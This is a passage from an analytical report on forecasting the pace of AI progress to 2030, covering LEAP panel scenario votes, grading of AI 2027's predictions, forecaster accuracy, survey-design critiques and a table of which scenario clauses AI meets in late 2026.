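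Training data could produce the same split. AI can generate mathematics problems, keep those whose solutions are verified and train on them. There is no comparable check for the quality of a novel, and Bengio and colleagues warn that training on unverified material can compound errors from one generation of models to the next. A narrow acceleration might meet the rapid clause on software by 2028 while progress on novels, films and household robots still fitted the moderate clauses.

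### What forecasters made of a threefold acceleration

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both quadruples it.

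That would be very hard to achieve. With compute growing 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so three years of growth in one would be about 3,400-fold. The participants did not expect the supply of chips to grow much faster. If compute kept growing 5-fold a year, algorithms would have to become nearly 700 times as efficient every year.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then estimated the chance again, supposing that AI had done better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' only to 20.5%. Yet the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They evidently saw a large gap between completing a month-long project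 and doing a researcher's job, and the failed research papers by AI agents in 2026 suggest they were right.

The survey covered only eight experts, so one person changing their mind could noticeably move the median, and METR treats the results as only suggestive. It also predates the developments of 2026. The classification may not depend much on the survey's answer, because the rapid scenario doesn't require a threefold acceleration. The present pace might be enough to produce much of the digital part of that scenario.

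### Deliberate brakes

Laboratories and governments can also deliberately slow AI progress. Noahpinion describes a debate in San Francisco over whether companies should "pace the frontier" to prevent an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues think political barriers deserve more weight because of how the Trump administration, which had been hands-off, reacted to Mythos.

How much a pause affects the classification depends mostly on its length. At 14 ECI points a year, a two-week halt in training would lower capability by about half a point, too little to detect. If every leading laboratory stopped for six months, AI would end 2030 about 7 points lower, at the level it would otherwise have reached in the middle of that year. The loss would be smaller if researchers kept improving algorithms and companies kept installing chips during the halt. A halt at a single laboratory may not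 lower the best available capability at all, because its competitors would continue.

Restrictions on release have even less effect, since an unreleased system can still count. Pauses could change which scenario occurs only if they lasted for years, if they kept AI from reaching a self-sustaining research loop, or if capability in 2030 was close to the boundary between scenarios anyway.

### How soon a change would show

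Suppose the pace changes tomorrow. The 90% interval around a recent record on the ECI extends about three points either way, so a gap of six points from the old trend would be fairly convincing. Starting from 14 points a year, it takes this long to open up:

| New pace, in ECI points a year | Time until the gap is six points |
|---|---|
| 42 (threefold acceleration) | 3 months |
| 28 (doubling) | 5 months |
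| 11 (mild slowdown) | 2 years |
| 7 (half the pace) | 10 months |
| 0 (stall) | 5 months |

These are minimum times, because laboratories have to release new models and Epoch AI has to score them. A single weak release may also reflect only one company's bad quarter. Ho and colleagues published their analysis showing the April 2024 speed-up only in late 2025. A mild slowdown that begins in 2029 might not be visible in the ECI when the panel votes.

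Changes in the drivers of progress can give earlier warning. A slowdown would probably show first in investment, because companies cut spending plans before they stop installing chips, and models trained on those chips come later still. An acceleration caused by the automation of AI research would show first inside the laboratories. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider this automation the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest that planners revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, and they warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s.

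Outsiders mostly have to rely on what laboratories choose to publish about their progress, but they can also watch the price of renting compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expects this price to rise if algorithms improve rapidly relative to the supply of chips, since each chip then does more valuable work. The price could also rise because a chip factory is delayed or customers are using more AI, so a rise is mainly a reason to examine the other evidence more closely.

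## Comparing events with dated forecasts

A trend line shows how fast AI is improving, but not whether that is faster or slower than people expected. To find out, a forecaster can take a detailed, dated forecast and check how far events have progressed along its timeline.

The pace multiplier is actual progress divided by the progress forecast for the same period. It is simplest to calculate in months. Suppose someone predicts that AI will reach a certain level in month 8, and AI reaches it in month 12. AI has made eight months of predicted progress in twelve months, so the multiplier is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. If that pace continues, an event predicted for month 24 will happen in month 36.

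A multiplier below 1 means only that progress is behind the forecast. If the forecast is extremely fast, AI can fall behind it and still be heading for the rapid scenario.

### Grading AI 2027

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by about the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later, so they thought events would more likely than not happen later than in the scenario.

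In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Central path of the project's April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| The same | Faster path on the published graph, which contained an error | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
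| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research through AI | Rising during 2025 | Behind |
| Compute | Rising during 2025 | Mostly on pace |

Multipliers are erratic over short periods because a small delay changes them a lot. The valuation was predicted for two months after publication but came after six, which gives 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The same four-month delay on a prediction for two years ahead would give 24 ÷ 28, or 0.86.

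Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories. The result was between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the kind of average, and they summarised it as roughly 65%. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 are about compute. If compute was exactly on pace, a mean of 75% implies that the other eight predictions averaged 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure because their uncertainty is mostly about how capable a given amount of compute will make AI, not how much compute there will be. That seems the right choice for classifying capability.

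Second Thoughts objects that even 65% mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the project's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. A reply defending the scenario cites revenue, which has since exceeded the prediction. Naam makes the stronger objection that the scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks AI can do. That is nearly seven doublings, or over two years of progress even at one doubling every four months.

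In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. These are averages since April 2025, so they understate a recent change. If the average was 65% over the first nine months and 75% over the first fifteen, it must have been about 90% over the last six. But the August grading dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come in low, so some of its increase may come from the choice of questions.

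The scenario reaches superintelligence about 33 months after its publication, and the LEAP panel votes about 69 months after it. At any constant multiplier above 0.48, superintelligence would therefore arrive before the vote. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, its events of 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect compute and staff to grow more slowly, which would shift that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

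The assumption of a constant multiplier is the weak point. The predictions graded so far cover the early part of the scenario, which mostly continues existing trends, whereas the later part depends on AI accelerating its own development. Progress at 75% of the predicted pace in 2026 is therefore little evidence that this acceleration will happen at 75% of the predicted pace, or at all.

### How the project's dates have moved

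The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have moved in both directions. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a further step, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. These are Kokotajlo's dates:

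| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Median November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* presented the AI Futures Project's December forecast as a delay because the project's model now put superintelligence in 2034. About three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported a return towards earlier dates.

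His colleagues were more cautious in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder was January 2030 and Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The simplest of their methods shows why the dates are so uncertain. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2 times, a speed-up of 20 times for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date is May 2029. If the remainder doubles every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, it is November 2027.

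METR's report on Anthropic then changed the project's forecasts. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a central estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They combined the 1.9 with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the 0.9 above the old pace is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4%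 chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They estimate that this AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It took 19 months to reach a level that the scenario reaches after about 24, which gives a multiplier of 1.26, although the average across all measures was about 0.75 in the summer. Both figures can be right, because AI can be behind the scenario in capability but ahead in its rate of improvement. In February, however, research speed-up had seemed to be the measure on which reality was furthest behind. Such a large reversal in nine months suggests that nobody can measure it well yet.

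Much therefore depends on one report. With METR's lowest value of 1.1, the speed-up from AI would be only 1.08 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders can't judge which value is best because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and most of the simple ones point to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since most rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's data. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi also finds earlier dates justified but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

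The project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a prediction of what will actually happen must also account for the chance of one. As a hypothetical example, suppose the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and that a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is then 48%. Even a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not be enough to classify progress as rapid, because the rapid scenario also includes robots that repair plumbing.

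### Superforecasters, experts and the LEAP panel

AI Futures is a small group with an unusually fast forecast. Larger groups have mostly erred in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 169 experts and superforecasters who made predictions in 2022. These are the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

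| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better on all four, though the outcomes still surprised them. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, on subjects from bioweapons to energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably but did not clearly beat the trend rule.

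Underestimates continued on the LEAP panel. The results in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute and from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% in 2030. Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% at the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025 |
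| METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Medians: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The most convincing miss is Todd's FrontierMath forecast. It was for 16 months ahead but came true within about four, a multiplier of at least 4, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel.

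The programming result is less solid than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, as a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes. The median expert was in effect predicting two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The best score on any later set would also count, so luck can only raise the final result. Even so, the score passed the forecast for 2030 within weeks.

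The experts' median forecast for METR's time horizon implies a doubling about every seven months from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. That is close to the trend since 2019 and slower than the trend since 2024. Todd made a similar mistake. He writes that his forecasts were often halfway between the two trends because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster one would last.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would have an 80% horizon of 8 hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median expert said 2030.

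### Company leaders and forecasts that ran ahead

Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, which corresponds to a pace multiplier between 0.33 and 1. If a leader said at the start of 2026 that something was two years away, the rule would place it between the start of 2028 and the start of 2032. That range is too wide to show whether it will happen by the end of 2030.

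Some claims did much worse. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year" as mostly false, though hard to judge because AI's abilities are so uneven. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and it did not. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof only about eight months after his deadline. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in which the median respondent expected AI to solve such a problem around 2054.

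Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated benchmark scores. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Respondents to a wider survey about 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. The SWE-bench score may have fallen short more because the benchmark has faulty tests than because AI progress was slow.

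Predictions about AI's effects on society have more often overestimated the pace of change. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario foresaw much of what happened by 2025, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected did not happen. The AI Futures Project's largest error in *AI 2027* was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though the project doubts it chose a good survey question. Firms also expected their use of AI to grow much faster in 2023 than it did. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

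### Are forecasters too slow?

The record supports some correction for forecasters underestimating AI, but there are three reasons not to move every forecast for 2030 towards the rapid scenario.

Forecasts that underestimate AI progress can be proved wrong sooner than those that overestimate it. If a panel predicts a score of 33% for 2030 and a model reaches it in 2025, the error is already clear. If the same panel predicts that robotaxis will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 and the true figure turns out to be 5%, the error won't be clear until 2030. Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts for that year, five much too low and five much too high. In 2026 a reviewer might find three or four clear failures, all too low, and wrongly conclude that the panel was biased toward slow progress. Questions whose deadlines have passed, such as those from the 2022 tournament, don't have this problem,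 so they deserve more weight than early failures of forecasts for 2030.

The misses are also correlated. Language models learned to reason much better than people expected in 2022, and that one development explains most of the results on the four AI questions from that tournament. Treating the questions as independent would make the experts' view about 65 times as well supported as the superforecasters', but the true ratio is probably closer to what a single question gives, between 2 and 4. A single wrong assumption can spoil a whole forecast. In a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a reader quotes a retrospective on Cotra's earlier model of AI progress. The model assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at 30% and just over six at 200%.

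Finally, nearly all the large surprises were in mathematics, code and revenue. Training on problems with checkable answers doesn't help a robot load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even among digital forecasts, the correction should differ by subject, because forecasters expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, while Todd notes that they were right to expect no large effects on output or employment by now.

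The 2022 tournament also included questions about machinery that someone has to build and pay for. On these, forecasters erred in the opposite direction and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the plants captured 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram, while the median forecast was 4.50 among superforecasters and 3.50 among experts. Household robots are a different technology, but they too need factories, parts and buyers before they can become cheap, so AI's success at mathematics is not a good reason to raise forecasts for them.

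## How expert panels classify the pace

Most forecasts AI has already exceeded were about a single measure, such as a FrontierMath score. In two large surveys, people forecast the classification itself, first as a share of votes and then as a probability.

### What LEAP's panel expected in 2025

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, the average expert expected 28% of the 2030 panel to choose the slow scenario and 23% to choose the rapid one, which leaves 49% for moderate. Superforecasters and members of the public also expected moderate to get the most votes. The groups differed mainly over the rapid scenario, as these figures from Murphy and colleagues show:

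| Group | Average forecast of the share choosing rapid | Middle half of respondents | Highest tenth of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 14% | 5–19% | 35% or more |
| Experts | 23% | 10–30% | 50% or more |
| Public | 26% | 12–35% | 50% or more |

Answers vary more within each group than between the groups. A quarter of experts expected at most 10% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, while a tenth expected at least 50% to choose it. In the written explanations, one expert saw wide agreement that AI was evolving rapidly, and another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

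The first three waves included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about powerful AI is common, made up 28% of the expert respondents but only 14% of the experts invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, which hardly changed the overall results.

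An expert's profession made little difference either. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers on all the questions that clearly concern AI progress. Only 7.8% of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small enough that moderate differences could have been missed, but the results don't support the common view that economists are more sceptical than engineers.

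Members of the public expected more votes for the rapid scenario than experts did, even though they expected less progress on most other questions. For example, their median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 50%, 25 points below the experts'. They may have thought the panel would be easily impressed, or some of them may have misread a long and complicated question. This one answer doesn't show that the public expected faster progress.

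### The reasons they gave

Respondents who expected fast progress mostly argued from trends. They cited years of steady gains from larger models, more data and more compute, as well as METR's time horizons and the possibility that AI would improve itself. If chips or energy ran short, they expected competing companies and countries to pay for more. Those who expected slow progress doubted that language models could improve much further without a new kind of AI. They also thought that energy, data, cost or poor reliability would slow progress, and one wrote that 2025 was the peak of AI hype.

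Forecasters on all sides doubted that robotics would progress rapidly, including some who expected rapid progress in most other areas. A roboticist expected sensors and communication delays to cause trouble "regardless of how good the brain is". Another respondent pointed out that companies had spent more than 15 years and 100 billion dollars on self-driving cars and were still expanding level-4 services.

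The doubts about language models have since proved inaccurate for mathematics and code. About a year before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their proofs, a mathematician on the panel was "deeply skeptical" that the models would ever excel at complex mathematics. The doubts about robots have been much more accurate.

Some respondents made similar forecasts but classified them differently. Two of them extrapolated METR's trend to AI that can do tasks lasting weeks or months by about the end of the decade. One called that a moderate world, while the other gave it as a reason to expect the rapid scenario. Better evidence about AI can't settle this disagreement, so it could well remain when the panel votes in December 2030.

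### Vote shares reported as probabilities

When Murphy and colleagues first published these panel-share forecasts on 10 November 2025, they presented them as probabilities, with a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

Suppose everyone were certain that the panel would split 28, 49 and 23. Moderate would be sure to win, so the chance of rapid winning would be zero, not 23%. The chance can also be much higher than 23%, because a forecaster who is unsure about the vote may report an average of the splits she considers possible. Each of these three imaginary forecasters could answer 28, 49 and 23:

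| What the forecaster believes | Chance that rapid gets the most votes |
|---|---|
| The panel will split exactly 28, 49 and 23 | 0% |
| There is a 25% chance that 80% of panelists choose rapid, and a 75% chance that 4% do | 25% |
| There is a 68% chance that rapid narrowly wins a three-way race with 34%, and a 32% chance that nobody chooses it | 68% |

The published shares therefore can't be converted into probabilities without knowing how uncertain the respondents were. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard, who first raised the problem, compared it to an election forecast. A prediction that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote does not mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

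The panel could also misjudge the state of AI. The blogger titotal gives the example of a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects the panel to choose rapid 90% of the time if progress is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses rapid is then 36%, well above the 23% chance she gives rapid progress itself.

It isn't clear which of these quantities respondents gave. The question and its scenario descriptions filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster later said that he had misread it. The institute scores answers by their squared error, which rewards people for giving the average share they expect. That average is 23% for the second forecaster in the table, who is certain that the true share will be either 4% or 80%. Few people would calculate an average in the middle of a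 survey, and if she gave the most likely share instead, she would answer 4%.

By early December the institute had corrected the wording in both the report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The version Wladawsky-Berger quotes has corrected wording for both the slow and rapid figures. The numbers stayed the same because they had been shares all along.

Ezra Karger, a co-author of both surveys, defended asking about a future panel. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas the institute can count votes and reward accurate forecasts. Even a panelist who would call any future rapid can honestly predict what the others will say. He also thought the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal largely accepts this, but replies that readers can't use a single number to separate what someone believes about AI from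 what they believe about the panel. titotal suggests asking for a direct probability as well as a forecast that the institute can score. That seems the better design, because readers mostly want the direct probability and researchers need a forecast they can score.

### Is the slow scenario too demanding?

Bouchard objected mainly to the scenarios. Even the slow one assumes that AI will achieve a lot, and respondents who expect less have no lower option. Calling such a world "slow" could also anchor respondents, pulling their estimates towards the starting point the survey gives them.

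In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. Bouchard cited a Metaculus forecast of mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot, and a Morgan Stanley analyst, known for his optimism about robots, who expected the necessary technology to take about another decade.

One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that more options would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. The author agreed that the published results should mention the "best matching" condition.

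This reply shows that the question covers every possible future, but it doesn't rule out anchoring, because respondents who understand "best matching" can still be influenced by the labels. Bouchard mentions a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the median date for human-level AI moved by 69 years, essentially because one version asked about "occupations" and the other about "tasks". That shows wording can matter a great deal. To find out whether it did here, the institute would have to give some respondents a different set of scenarios and compare the answers.

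Anchoring matters less when predicting a vote than in an ordinary opinion poll. The 2030 panel will choose from the same three descriptions, so if the labels influence people, they will probably influence the vote too. A good forecaster would allow for that. The framing still limits what the result means. If 28% of panelists choose slow, some of them may think that AI hardly improved after 2025, while others may think that it achieved everything in the slow description.

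AI's success since then at coding jobs and mathematical proofs has undermined Bouchard's estimate for digital work. That success is hard to reconcile with odds of less than one in a thousand, unless those odds depended almost entirely on robots. Bouchard's objection remains reasonable for household robots. If AI did most office work but couldn't load a dishwasher, it would fall short of part of the slow description and exceed other parts.

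### Probabilities from economists and other groups

Karger and colleagues asked respondents directly for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers who work on AI, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The economists gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress and 38.6% to slow progress. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030.

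The 38.6% and LEAP's 28% don't show that economists are more sceptical than other experts, because one figure is a probability and the other is a share of votes. The economists on LEAP's panel also mostly answered like the rest of the panel. A fair comparison would require asking both groups the same question at the same time.

Without assuming a particular scenario, the median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year in every group, including the economists. This was somewhat optimistic, since government agencies and private forecasters typically expected 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. For the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 3.3% a year up to 2030, and the experts' forecasts rose to around 4%. Growth of 4% would be high for the United States, but its economy grew by more than that each year in the late 1990s.

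Without assuming a scenario, the groups expected only a small fall in the share of adults who work or look for work. An ageing population would cause such a fall anyway, so a small fall would not help much in telling the scenarios apart.

### Why GDP is a weak signal

Karger and colleagues also found that the economic forecasts differed mostly because forecasters disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how capable AI would become.

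An invented example shows how this can happen. Two economists put the chance of the rapid scenario at 20% and 40%, but both expect growth of 3.5% if it happens and 2.5% if it doesn't. Their overall forecasts are 2.7% and 2.9%. Two others both put the chance at 30% and expect growth of 2.5% if the scenario doesn't happen, but one expects 3% if it does and the other expects 6%. Their overall forecasts are 2.65% and 3.55%. The second pair's forecasts are more than four times as far apart as the first pair's, even though the second pair agree on how likely the rapid scenario is.

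Experts can reasonably disagree this much about the economic effects because they also depend on adoption. Several LEAP respondents expected bottlenecks, which are parts of the economy that AI can't speed up and so limit everything else. One gave the example of the Suez Canal, where a blockage costs more when the world ships more goods.

For the same reasons, growth is a poor guide to which scenario is coming true. Five years of growth at 3.3% instead of 2.5% would make the US economy only about 4% larger. Recessions, wars and interest rates can easily have an effect of that size. Suppose these other influences give average growth over five years a standard deviation of one percentage point around its forecast. The likelihood ratios, comparing the median economist's forecast for the rapid scenario with the forecast that assumes no scenario, would then be:

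| Average growth over five years | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.4 in favour of the general forecast |
| 3.3% | 1.4 in favour of the rapid forecast |
| 4.0% | 2.4 in favour of the rapid forecast |

Even a boom would therefore be only modest evidence for the rapid scenario, and ordinary growth would hardly count against it. The comparison slightly understates how much the scenarios differ, because the general forecast includes some chance of rapid progress. The panel will have to vote before the government publishes growth figures for the last quarter of 2030.

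Other social outcomes have similar problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. The gap is larger than for growth, but reported losses had already doubled between 2022 and 2025, and the total depends on how many victims report to the FBI.

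Global life satisfaction is an extreme case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the tenth wave, reports that median forecasts of it hardly differed between the scenarios. If those forecasts are right, a survey of how satisfied people are in 2030 would provide almost no evidence about the pace of AI progress.

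### What the panel expected in 2026

In its eighth wave, in the spring of 2026, LEAP asked panelists when the rapid scenario would arrive, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no forecasts for that question. The closest published results are for AGI, defined to exclude physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

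Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance of agreement on AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These results are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers, but they make the old misreading of the 23% as a probability look even less plausible. If it were one, experts would have considered the rapid scenario at the end of 2030 at least as likely as AGI by 2039, even though the rapid scenario also requires very capable robots, which AGI on this definition does not.

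The wording "best matching" explains part of the mismatch, since a world can be closest to the rapid description without meeting all of it. The AGI definition is also strict. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single one that is hard for AI could delay AGI for years. A forecaster who uses the 2050 date as evidence against "rapid" in 2030 should allow for both differences.

The eighth wave also repeated a question from 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Respondents used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, while the public's view hardly changed.

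Experts and superforecasters therefore moved slightly towards a larger impact. This shift is only indirect evidence of how they would now classify progress by 2030, because impact also depends on adoption and 2040 is ten years after the vote. The shift also came before the autumn's proofs and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

In the ninth and tenth waves, which ran from May to July 2026, the panel forecast what would follow from slow or rapid progress, not which was more likely. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. The median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress.

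The published splits between the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios are old for such a fast-moving subject. LEAP's split is from the summer of 2025, and Karger and colleagues finished collecting answers in February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

A forecaster can still use the economists' probabilities as a starting point. If she thinks the results of 2026 were three times as likely under moderate or rapid progress as under slow progress, the economists' combined probability for moderate and rapid rises from 61.4% to 83%. If she gives robots more weight and chooses a ratio of 1.5, it rises to about 70%. To divide that total between moderate and rapid, she needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other.

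## Observations that would separate the scenarios by 2030

To divide that total, a forecaster first needs to know how much of each description AI already meets. The largest recent change is in freelance work. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Remote Labor Index on 10 November 2026, with 41.3% of the projects completed to a professional's standard. The record in July was 15.8%. If the odds of success had kept growing as they had until July, the November figure would have been only about 31%.

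The jump comes from one model. Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, and Fable 5.1, the leader's direct predecessor, completed 17.9%. A bigger budget or a better harness could explain part of the large difference between the two versions. The result will be more convincing if another laboratory's model also reaches 40%.

### Late 2026, clause by clause

In the table below, "partly met" means that AI satisfies a clause for some of the work the clause covers. "Unknown" means that the evidence doesn't match the clause closely enough to decide whether AI meets it. The last two columns apply the institute's cost and reliability conditions to the most demanding clause that AI has at least partly met, or to the slow clause if there is none.

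| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Main evidence | Cheap enough? | Reliable enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Tests on paid work, time horizons | Probably | Only for well-specified code |
| Customer service and office work | Unknown | Unknown | Not met | Spending data, office tests | Probably | Unknown |
| Research | Met | Partly met | Not met | Checked proofs, laboratories' reports | Varies widely | Only where a computer can check |
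| Writing | Unknown | Unknown | Not met | Readers' opinions | Probably | Unknown |
| Music | Unknown | Unknown | Not met | Audio-editing projects | Unknown | Unknown |
| Assistance and management | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Computer-use tests, demonstrations | Unknown | No |
| Driving | Met | Not met | Not met | Robotaxi trips | Unknown | Within the service's limits |
| Household robots | Unknown | Not met | Not met | Demonstrations, simulations | Unknown | Unknown |
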